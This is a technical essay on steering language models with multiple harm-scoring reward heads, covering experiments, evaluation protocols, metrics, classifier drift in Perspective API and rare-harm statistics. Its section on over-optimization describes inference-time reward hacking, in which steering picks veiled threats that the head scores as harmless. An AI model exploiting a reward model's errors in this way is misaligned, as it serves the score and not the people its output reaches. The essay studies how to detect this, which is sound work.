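Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model. Each pair of answers updates only the shared backbone and the head for that pair's objective, so no head receives conflicting updates from different objectives.

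One experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on competition mathematics. The objectives were correct answers and engaging explanations, as judged by a larger Qwen model.

| Weights (accuracy, engagement) | Correct | Engaging |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.1% | 50.1% |
| 1, 0 | 73.5% | 86.7% |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 73.5% | 86.4% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| 0.25, 0.75 | 71.9% | 87.7% |
| 0, 1 | 72.7% | 88.4% |

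Changing the weights on the two heads has very little effect, although Shen and colleagues describe it as smooth control with limited interference. Moving all the weight from one head to the other changes engagement by less than two percentage points, which is not much more than the variation between runs. Training raised engagement by more than 36 points. Using the accuracy head alone produces almost all of this gain, even though the engagement examples never changed that head's own parameters. The most likely explanation is that these examples changed the backbone, which both heads use.

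If the harm heads shared a backbone with the language model that writes the text, setting a head's weight to zero would not undo what its training had done to that backbone. This would be a serious problem for harm categories. A separate reward model avoids it because its backbone never writes the text, so setting all steering weights to zero restores the original language model.

An experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness as objectives. An equal mix of the helpfulness and honesty heads scored 0.641 for helpfulness and 0.369 for honesty, compared with 0.631 and 0.347 for the helpfulness head alone and 0.626 and 0.352 for the honesty head alone. The mix beat each head on that head's own objective, so there was no trade-off between helpfulness and honesty for the weights to control.

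The heads did separate slightly when Shen and colleagues used 7,500 pairs in which the more helpful answer was the less honest one. The helpfulness head then scored 0.620 for helpfulness and 0.350 for honesty, and the honesty head scored 0.605 and 0.360. An ordinary model with one head for both objectives scored 0.340 and 0.073, down from 0.580 and 0.304 before training. This is good evidence that separate heads protect training from contradictory examples, even though adjusting their weights later allows only small changes.

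They also trained a model with five heads, two for the mathematics objectives and three for the others. It improved on the original Qwen model on all five objectives, but most gains were small. Helpfulness rose from 0.647 to 0.653 and honesty from 0.446 to 0.452. Adding the three heads did little damage to the mathematics objectives. Accuracy was the same as the two-headed model's, and the share of engaging explanations was 85.9 per cent, compared with 87.3 per cent for the two-headed model.

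#### Steering with outside scorers

Shen and colleagues also steered models with separate scorers, sampling five candidate steps at a time and keeping the one with the highest score. This had larger effects than changing the head weights. In programming dialogues between a tutor and a simulated student, an accuracy scorer raised accuracy from about 64 to 71 per cent but lowered engagement from 34 to 27 per cent. An engagement scorer raised engagement to 47 per cent without lowering accuracy, so testing only that scorer would have missed the conflict.

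Steering the Llama model with the truthfulness scorer raised truthfulness from 0.190 to 0.330, and steering with the honesty scorer raised it to 0.338. The two scorers had nearly the same effect on truthfulness, and toxicity and insult heads might similarly overlap in their effect on insults. These figures come from reward models trained for the same objectives used to steer the text, so an independent judge might find smaller gains.

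### Predicting which objectives need their own weight

Tsoi and Dönmez tested two measurements that a developer might use before training to predict whether two objectives will conflict. The first is the conflict rate, which is the share of answer pairs, excluding ties, in which the better answer on one objective is the worse one on the other. The second is the correlation between the two objectives' scores on answers from a reference model, which has been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences.

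Researchers paired helpfulness with one other objective at a time and trained a language model at each of five or six weightings of the two. They then checked whether each model improved on the reference model in both objectives.

| Objective paired with helpfulness | Source of ratings | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 0.98 | 2.7% | All |
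| Coherence | People | 0.91 | 6.7% | All |
| Complexity | People | 0.10 | 20.2% | 2 of 5 |
| Longer answers | People | −0.16 | 22.6% | 1 of 6 |
| Shorter answers | People | 0.16 | 77.4% | None |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 0.85 | 18.1% | None |
| Instruction-following | GPT-4 | 0.88 | 16.4% | None |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 0.81 | 19.2% | None |

With human ratings, the measurements predicted the results well. Correctness and helpfulness improved together at every weight, so giving users a separate control for each would imply a trade-off that does not exist. Shorter answers conflicted with helpfulness, which was much clearer from the conflict rate than from the correlation.

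The predictions failed with GPT-4's ratings. Although the correlations were high, no model improved on both objectives, largely because the trained models gave long, repetitive answers. These ran to as many as about 970 words, and nearly all of them repeated at least one four-token phrase. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with a penalty on repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Helpfulness scores then exceeded the reference model's at every weight for all three pairs. Honesty and instruction-following scores did too, but truthfulness scores remained below the reference model's. Most of the apparent conflict may therefore have come from repetition, though a judge that gives repetitive answers lower scores could produce the same pattern.

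The study is limited because it always pairs helpfulness with one other objective, trains each model only once, and uses only reward models for scoring.

### What this implies for seven harm labels

None of these experiments weights one harm category against another. They vary helpfulness, harmlessness, humour, honesty, truthfulness, accuracy, engagement and style, and harmlessness is always a single score. They partly support the third premise, because they show that weights on outside scorers can shift a text a long way in the intended direction. They also show that side effects are common and that equal changes in a weight can have unequal effects. The only support so far for trading off threats against insults is the mathematics of a single step and an analogy with these broader objectives.

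The two measurements could still be applied to the 21 pairs that seven harm labels make. Insult and toxicity overlap so much in Jigsaw's data that they would probably need only one control. Severe toxicity and toxicity would probably also have a low conflict rate.

For threats and insults, the two measurements give opposite results. Among the 7,459 toxic comments about LGBTQIA+ people described earlier, 25 were both threats and insults, 3 were only threats, about 2,200 were only insults and about 5,200 were neither. A pair of comments counts towards the conflict rate only if the two comments differ on both labels. In about 130,000 such pairs (25 × 5,200), one comment has both harms and the other has neither, so the labels agree on which is worse. In about 6,600 pairs (3 × 2,200), one comment is only a threat and the other is only an insult, so the labels disagree. The conflict rate is 6,600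 / 136,600, or about 5 per cent.

The conflict rate is a better guide to how these labels interact than their correlation, because it leaves out the many ties between comments that contain no threat. The correlation is 0.08, which would suggest that the labels barely interact. But both measurements describe comments that people wrote, and the language model's output may have a different mix of harms.

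A low conflict rate also means something different for harms than for the objectives in Tsoi and Dönmez. If helpfulness and correctness rarely conflict, one model can serve everyone without separate controls. With harms, an operator may want to allow one but not another, as when a crime novelist needs a villain who makes threats but is never rude. A low conflict rate then means that the data contain few examples from which the heads could learn the difference, so training might produce only one control when the operator needs two.

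The trade-off during decoding depends on whether the heads rank the current candidates in opposite orders. How often they do so can differ considerably from how often the labels conflict on whole comments. In the invented parking example, the insult and threat heads give opposite rankings for every pair of candidates that differ on both scores, so the conflict rate at this step is 100 per cent.

A developer could calculate this rate during the earlier test that compares the heads' scores across the top candidates. The sample should consist mainly of prefixes where the candidates' threat scores differ noticeably, because elsewhere the threat head's ranking is mostly noise.

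## Measuring whether each category can be controlled

Testing whether a steering weight β_i controls its harm category requires measuring whether raising β_i steadily lowers harm i, how much the other harms change, and what happens to the fluency and usefulness of the text. The published RAD experiments provide the first measurement and part of the third, but only for toxicity. Troshin and colleagues acknowledge that lowering toxicity might introduce other harms, but they scored the steered text only for toxicity.

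### A protocol

A test needs a baseline that sets all steering weights to zero but uses the same prompts and number of candidates per step as the steered text. Otherwise, a change in sampling method could look like an effect of steering.

The developer then raises one weight at a time, leaves the others at zero, and measures the share of continuations that contain the harm that head scores. Plotting this share against the weight gives the head's response curve. Testing four weights for each of seven heads, plus the shared baseline, requires 29 settings. At 250,000 continuations per setting, as in the RAD tests, the total is 7.25 million continuations.

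A good response curve keeps falling until the harm is rare. If it levels off while the harm is still common, the head probably fails to detect some forms of that harm.

Equal weights have unequal effects, so a fair comparison of side effects uses, for each head, the weight that halves its own harm. The developer can read this weight, β_i*, off the response curve. The off-target effect of head i on harm j is then

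O_ij = (H_j(β_i*) − H_j(0)) / H_j(0)

where H_j(0) is the share of continuations with harm j in the baseline, and H_j(β_i*) is the share when only head i is steering. Seven heads and seven harms give a seven-by-seven table. The excerpt below shows four of each, with a column for perplexity. All its numbers are invented.

| Weight raised | Toxicity | Insult | Obscene | Threat | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
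| Toxicity | −50% | −48% | −52% | −30% | +6% |
| Insult | −45% | −50% | −47% | +8% | +6% |
| Obscene | −14% | −12% | −50% | −2% | +3% |
| Threat | −3% | −2% | −1% | −50% | +15% |

In this example, the toxicity and insult weights have similar effects, except on threats. The obscene row shows that the obscene weight has little effect on the other harms, but the obscene column shows that the insult weight also halves obscenity. An operator could therefore remove swearing while keeping most insults, but not the reverse.

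Percentage changes make small changes in rare harms look large, so the table should also give the actual shares. If 4 per cent of continuations contain insults and 0.2 per cent contain threats, a rise of 0.02 percentage points in each increases insults by 0.5 per cent and threats by 10 per cent. At a single decoding step, a small increase in β_i changes head j's average score at the same rate as a small increase in β_j changes head i's, because both rates are −Cov(s_i, s_j). The two heads can still have very different percentages in the table.

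Raising one weight at a time also misses interactions between weights. In the parking example, raising the threat weight partly undid the effect of the insult weight. Testing eight more settings would reveal the main interactions: one with all seven heads steering, and seven that each leave out one head.

Usefulness needs to be measured with separate prompts, because a refusal scores zero on every harm and would look perfect in the table above. For a chatbot, the prompts could include ordinary questions with checkable answers and requests that legitimately involve harm, such as summarizing an assault trial or writing a villain's dialogue. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training with reward models, lists excessive refusals among the common signs that early chat models had optimized their reward too far.

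### Faults of the usual metrics

The toxic rate used in the RAD experiments depends on how many continuations the language model writes for each prompt. If every continuation independently has a probability p of containing a harm, the chance that at least one of n contains it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At p = 0.2 per cent, the chance of at least one toxic continuation is 1 per cent for 5 continuations, 5 per cent for 25 and 18 per cent for 100, all for the same model. Average max toxicity rises with n for the same reason. This matters in practice because some benchmarks use a small n. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) reports that Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a widely used public benchmark, generates only five continuations per prompt. HELM's main toxicity metric is the toxic fraction, the share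 of all continuations that count as toxic. Its expected value doesn't depend on n, so it is a better basis for response curves.

Perplexity is low for predictable text, whether or not the text is good. "It was a good day and we had a good time" is easier to predict than a precise sentence about an unusual subject, and a phrase repeated several times is easier still. Steering that makes every answer bland can therefore appear to improve fluency. Alongside their reward scores, Tsoi and Dönmez report the average answer length and the share of answers that repeat a four-token phrase, which would help to catch this.

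MAUVE compares steered with unsteered text, so a perfect score would mean that steering had changed nothing, including the harms. MAUVE is also too coarse for rare categories. Troshin and colleagues used one cluster for every ten texts, and the metric compares how often steered and unsteered texts fall into each cluster. If two texts in a thousand contain threats, removing both hardly changes these frequencies, and neither does stopping the model from mentioning a small minority.

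A single toxicity score can hide a shift from one harm to another. Suppose steering lowers the share of texts with insults from 4 to 3 per cent and raises the share with threats from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. If no text contains both, the share of harmful texts falls by 14 per cent, from 4.2 to 3.6 per cent, even though threats have tripled.

### Counting rare harms

Roughly 0.2 per cent of Jigsaw's comments contain a threat. At that rate, 25,000 continuations would include about 50 with threats. If threats occur independently, the standard deviation of the count is about its square root, so the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √50, or about 14, which is 28 per cent of the count. With 250,000 continuations, the count would be about 500 and the margin 9 per cent.

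The difference between two settings carries the uncertainty of both counts. In the invented table, the insult weight raises threats by 8 per cent, for example from 500 to 540 texts. The standard deviation of the difference is √(500 + 540), or about 32, so a rise of 40 could easily be chance. Even 250,000 texts per setting would not be enough to tell whether this side effect was real.

The true margins are wider because continuations of the same prompt are not independent. A prompt about a kidnapping may lead to several threats and one about gardening to none. If m is the number of continuations per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them, the variance of the count grows by a factor of about

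1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 3.4, and the margins grow in proportion to its square root, from 28 to 51 per cent and from 9 to 16 per cent. Using more prompts with fewer continuations each gives smaller margins for the same total number of continuations. If the 250,000 continuations came from 50,000 prompts with five each, the factor would be 1.4 and the second margin would be about 10 per cent instead of 16.

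Tsoi and Dönmez calculate their margins with a paired bootstrap. A developer could do the same here by drawing many random samples of prompts, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the difference between two settings for each sample. If each sample keeps all the continuations of a prompt together, the results reflect how similar those continuations are. The spread of the differences gives the margin.

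Using prompts that often lead to threats also reduces the number of continuations needed. If 5 per cent of continuations contained a threat, 25,000 continuations would yield about 1,250 threats and a margin of error of 6 per cent, before correcting for repeated prompts. The result would apply only to such prompts, so the developer would still need a smaller test on ordinary ones.

Errors by the classifier that counts threats can also distort the measured effect of steering. Suppose the classifier flags 90 per cent of threats and 0.5 per cent of all other texts. If 0.2 per cent of texts are threats, it flags 0.68 per cent of texts, mostly false alarms. If steering then halves the number of threats, the flagged share falls only to 0.59 per cent, which is a reduction of 13 per cent instead of the true 50 per cent.

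Human raters can correct much of this error by reading the flagged texts, which would number about 1,700 in 250,000. They should also read a random sample of the rest, since the classifier may miss almost all veiled threats. They should not know which setting produced a text, and should judge each harm separately.

### Perspective API as the judge

Nearly all the toxicity figures for RAD come from Perspective API, which has changed considerably. When Gehman and colleagues scored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts before September 2020, 21,744 counted as toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same prompts in February 2023, the number fell by almost half, to 11,676.

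Threat and severe toxicity scores changed even more than toxicity scores. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the change with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift that turns the old distribution of scores into the new one. The distance was 0.097 for toxicity, 0.153 for severe toxicity and 0.189 for threat, which had the largest of any attribute. Anyone who compares new threat scores with ones from 2020 could therefore mistake a change in Perspective for an effect of steering.

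These changes also affected comparisons between models. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the HELM results, the benchmark had been running for only about six months, but the toxic fraction changed for 13 of the 37 models. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place, where first is the least toxic.

Perspective may also share some of the heads' mistakes. Jigsaw developed it with a Google team and published the Civil Comments data used to train RAD's heads. Even if Perspective was trained on different comments, their labels probably came from a similar annotation scheme. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that Perspective often misses implicit hate speech and penalizes people who argue against hate. If a threat head also misses implicit threats, steering could replace "I'll break your nose" with "It would be a shame if something happened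 to you", and both the head and Perspective would score the new text as less threatening.

Hartmann and colleagues also describe two technical problems with Perspective. Its scores assume an even mix of toxic and non-toxic text, so a threat score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of such texts are threats, or that half of readers would call them threats. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which is enough for RAD's 20-token continuations but could leave out most of a chatbot's answer.

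#### An open classifier

Troshin and colleagues repeated their evaluation with an open toxicity classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The relative results were similar, but the toxic rates were very different. The table gives the rates for RAD-V with 20 candidates.

| β | Toxic rate, Perspective | Toxic rate, open classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 9.7% |
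| 100 | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| 300 | 0.1% | 1.1% |

The toxic rate falls at every step whether it is measured with Perspective or the open classifier, which is good evidence that the weight controls toxicity. The size of the effect is much less certain, because from β = 10 to β = 100 the rate falls by a factor of about 15 with Perspective and about 4 with the open classifier.

Some close comparisons also change with the classifier used for scoring. At β = 100, the RAD-Q model trained on human labels has a slightly lower average max toxicity than RAD-V when scored by Perspective (0.143 against 0.149), but a higher one when scored by the open classifier (0.084 against 0.072). Classifiers are probably less reliable for rare harms such as threats, so two of them could give different results on whether a side effect exists.

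#### After Perspective closes

Researchers will soon have to replace the Perspective API, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day of service. Jigsaw stopped handling requests for access or higher quotas in February 2026, and it offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

Hartmann and colleagues found no existing classifier that has both a clear definition of what it measures and a fixed version that researchers can cite. Some classifiers suit harm heads better than others.

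- Detoxify is open, so a researcher can keep a fixed copy, but it learned from Jigsaw's public competition datasets. It would be a poor judge of RAD's heads, which learned from one of the same datasets.

- OpenAI's moderation service is free and scores 13 fixed categories. OpenAI can change the model behind the service's name, so the drift could happen again.

- Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are open models that read their category definitions from the prompt. A developer could give them definitions of Jigsaw's seven labels, but would have to publish the exact prompt and first check the answers against human ratings for each label.

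Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers reported alongside them. They also released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. These scores don't cover newly generated text, but researchers can use them to compare a replacement with Perspective on the same texts.

Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers, whichever judge they use, to publish the generated texts and the date of scoring, and to rescore older texts before comparing them with new ones. For long-running benchmarks, they suggest rescoring a fixed control set whenever a model is added. If the control set's scores have changed, the earlier results need rescoring too.

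People can recognize meaning that a classifier misses, but having them read thousands of threats and slurs is expensive and can harm them. A chat model can read more texts, and the developer can prompt it about each harm separately. But it may make the same errors as the reward model, especially if both learned from similar labels. A reasonable compromise is to have people label a few thousand texts, including many that the heads score low, and use these labels to estimate the chat model's error rate for each harm.

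### When steering exploits a head's mistakes

At a high steering weight, the system may produce text that the head scores as harmless but people consider harmful, which is called over-optimization. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data but badly on new data. In over-optimization, the score improves even on new text, but it stops reflecting what people want.

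In an invented example, three candidates at one decoding step lead to an open threat, a veiled threat and a harmless remark, whose real levels of harm are 1, 0.9 and 0. The threat head scores them 0.6, 0.02 and 0.05, so it rates the veiled threat as slightly safer than the harmless remark.

| β | Open threat | Veiled threat | Harmless remark | Average head score | Average real harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
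| 0 | 20% | 10% | 70% | 0.157 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0% | 16% | 84% | 0.046 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0% | 39% | 61% | 0.038 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0% | 74% | 26% | 0.028 | 0.67 |

A modest weight removes the open threat and halves the real harm. After that, steering can only choose between the other two candidates, which the head ranks in the wrong order. As the weight increases further, the average head score keeps falling, but the real harm rises to more than twice its original level.

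The covariance rule explains the turn. As β increases, the average real harm changes at the rate −Cov(s, t), where t is the real harm of each candidate. The covariance is positive while the open threat is still likely, because its score and its harm are both high. Once the threat's probability is close to zero, the head's small mistake determines the sign of the covariance.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem in systems that sample several complete answers and keep the one with the highest reward. The paper compares it to an auction in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. As more answers are sampled, the selected answer is more likely to be one the reward model overrates. The paper defines the hacking threshold as the point after which true quality falls even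 as the reward keeps rising.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. The theorem seems to need an extra condition, because if true quality rises, falls and rises again as the reward increases, stronger selection can produce the same pattern. A developer should therefore measure the whole response curve instead of stopping at the first dip.

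*TESS 2* (2025) directly measures over-optimization during generation. TESS 2 is a diffusion language model, which refines a whole answer over many steps instead of writing it from left to right, and a reward model's gradients guide each step. A guidance weight of 0.25 raised TESS 2's score on AlpacaEval, a test of answer quality, by 3 points. Somewhat higher weights still helped a little, but much higher ones produced text that was mostly dashes, which the reward model still scored highly.

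The weights at which this happened do not apply to RAD, which adds rewards to logits and considers only the top candidates. But Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) also report in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* that over-optimization occurs in methods that steer a fixed language model, and that limiting the range of the reward reduces it. They prove that this limit also restricts how far the steered text can move from the original. Jigsaw-style scores already lie roughly between 0 and 1, so the steering weight sets this limit for harm heads.

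In RAD's results, toxicity scores from both Perspective and the open classifier fall at every step up to β = 300, while fluency gets worse. This suggests that real toxicity does not rise again in that range, though the evidence is weaker for veiled threats than for obvious toxicity because both classifiers may miss them.

A developer can check for over-optimization by plotting each head's average score and the harm rate according to an independent judge against the head's steering weight. If the score keeps falling after the harm rate has levelled off or begun to rise, a higher weight has no benefit. The judge should be a person or a classifier trained on different labels.

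### Summarizing several harms at once

Hypervolume reduces a Pareto front to one number. For two harms, it is the area between the front and a reference point chosen to be worse than every outcome. Suppose the front consists of A (2 per cent insults, 10 per cent threats), B (7 and 7) and C (10 and 2), and the reference point is 12 per cent of each. Between 2 and 7 per cent insults, the area is 5 × (12 − 10) = 10. Between 7 and 10 it is 3 × (12 − 7) = 15, and between 10 and 12 it is 2 × (12 − 2) = 20, which gives a total hypervolume of 45.

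The choice of reference point affects how much each outcome adds to the hypervolume. Without B, the hypervolume would be 36, so B adds 25 per cent. If the reference point were 20 per cent of each harm, the hypervolume would be 269 with B and 260 without it, so B would add only 3 per cent. Hypervolumes from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same reference point.

With seven harms, the area becomes a seven-dimensional volume. If one system's single best outcome is twice as far from the reference point as another's on every harm, its hypervolume is 128 times as large. Random errors also tend to inflate the figure, because the front keeps the settings that happened to score best. A high hypervolume doesn't mean the weights are easy to use. GenARM had a good front but matched the requested preferences poorly.

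Requesting particular combinations of harms is a more informative test of separate harm heads. CompMCTG, a benchmark from 2024, does this for attributes such as sentiment, topic and tense, and tests whether a model can produce combinations that were missing from its training data. For harms, a developer could similarly request threats without insults, or obscenity without identity attacks, and count how often the text contains exactly the permitted harms. Seven on-or-off settings have 128 combinations, so the developer would have to choose a few that operators need. A good first choice would be threats without rude language, which the crime novelist needs for a polite but threatening villain.
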